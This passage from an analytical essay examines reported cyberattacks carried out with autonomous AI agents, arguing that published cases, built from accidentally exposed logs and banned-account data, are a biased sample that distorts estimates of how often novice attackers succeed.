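Failed attacks can cost little. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) describes a campaign in which agents attacked more than 1,200 websites and breached over 100 companies, or about one company for every 12 websites. Some of the successful breaches cost roughly $50. If every attempt cost $50, each breach would cost about $600 including the failures.

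### Cases missing from the record

Most of these detailed records exist because someone was careless. The firewall operator left files on an open server, and the operator with the CV worked on a server while its owner was watching it. Cisco Talos used logs that attackers had exposed by accident, and Google's evidence also came from an exposed server. The security company CloudSEK studied an agent-driven operation after the operator left a working folder public. The folder held records of more than 12,000 website break-ins.

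We therefore can't conclude from these cases that attackers who use agents usually expose themselves, or that most of them are novices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 novices and 500 experts carry out attacks, and that 10% of the novices but 1% of the experts leave their logs in the open. Researchers would recover logs from 50 novices and five experts, so novices would make up 91% of the attackers whose logs were recovered but only half of all attackers.

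Failed attempts are missing too. A novice who gives up without getting into anything leaves little for a security company to write about, so published cases make novices look more successful than they are. Undetected successes make them look less successful. Some may never come to light, because an attacker who runs a model on a private computer leaves no logs with an AI company, as flyingpenguin points out. Nobody knows which group is larger.

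Greater attention may also explain part of the growth in reported attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* warns that it counts only incidents that people noticed and wrote up. Only 57 of its 289 entries have reports from two or more independent publishers. Many publishers of such reports sell security services or AI models, and a novice's successful attacks make a better story than failed ones.

The recorded attacks are a biased sample, but however many operators failed, they still show that a low-skilled operator with agents can breach companies, since one breached 14. They are much weaker evidence about weapons that could cause mass harm, where outcomes are harder to see and attempts are harder to repeat.

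To estimate how often novices succeed, researchers would need records from a representative sample of people who tried, including those who failed. AI companies are in the best position to assemble one from their own users. The 832 accounts that Anthropic analysed are not representative, because Anthropic had already banned them all and selected those with enough detail to assess. They probably exclude novices who sent a few vague messages and then gave up.
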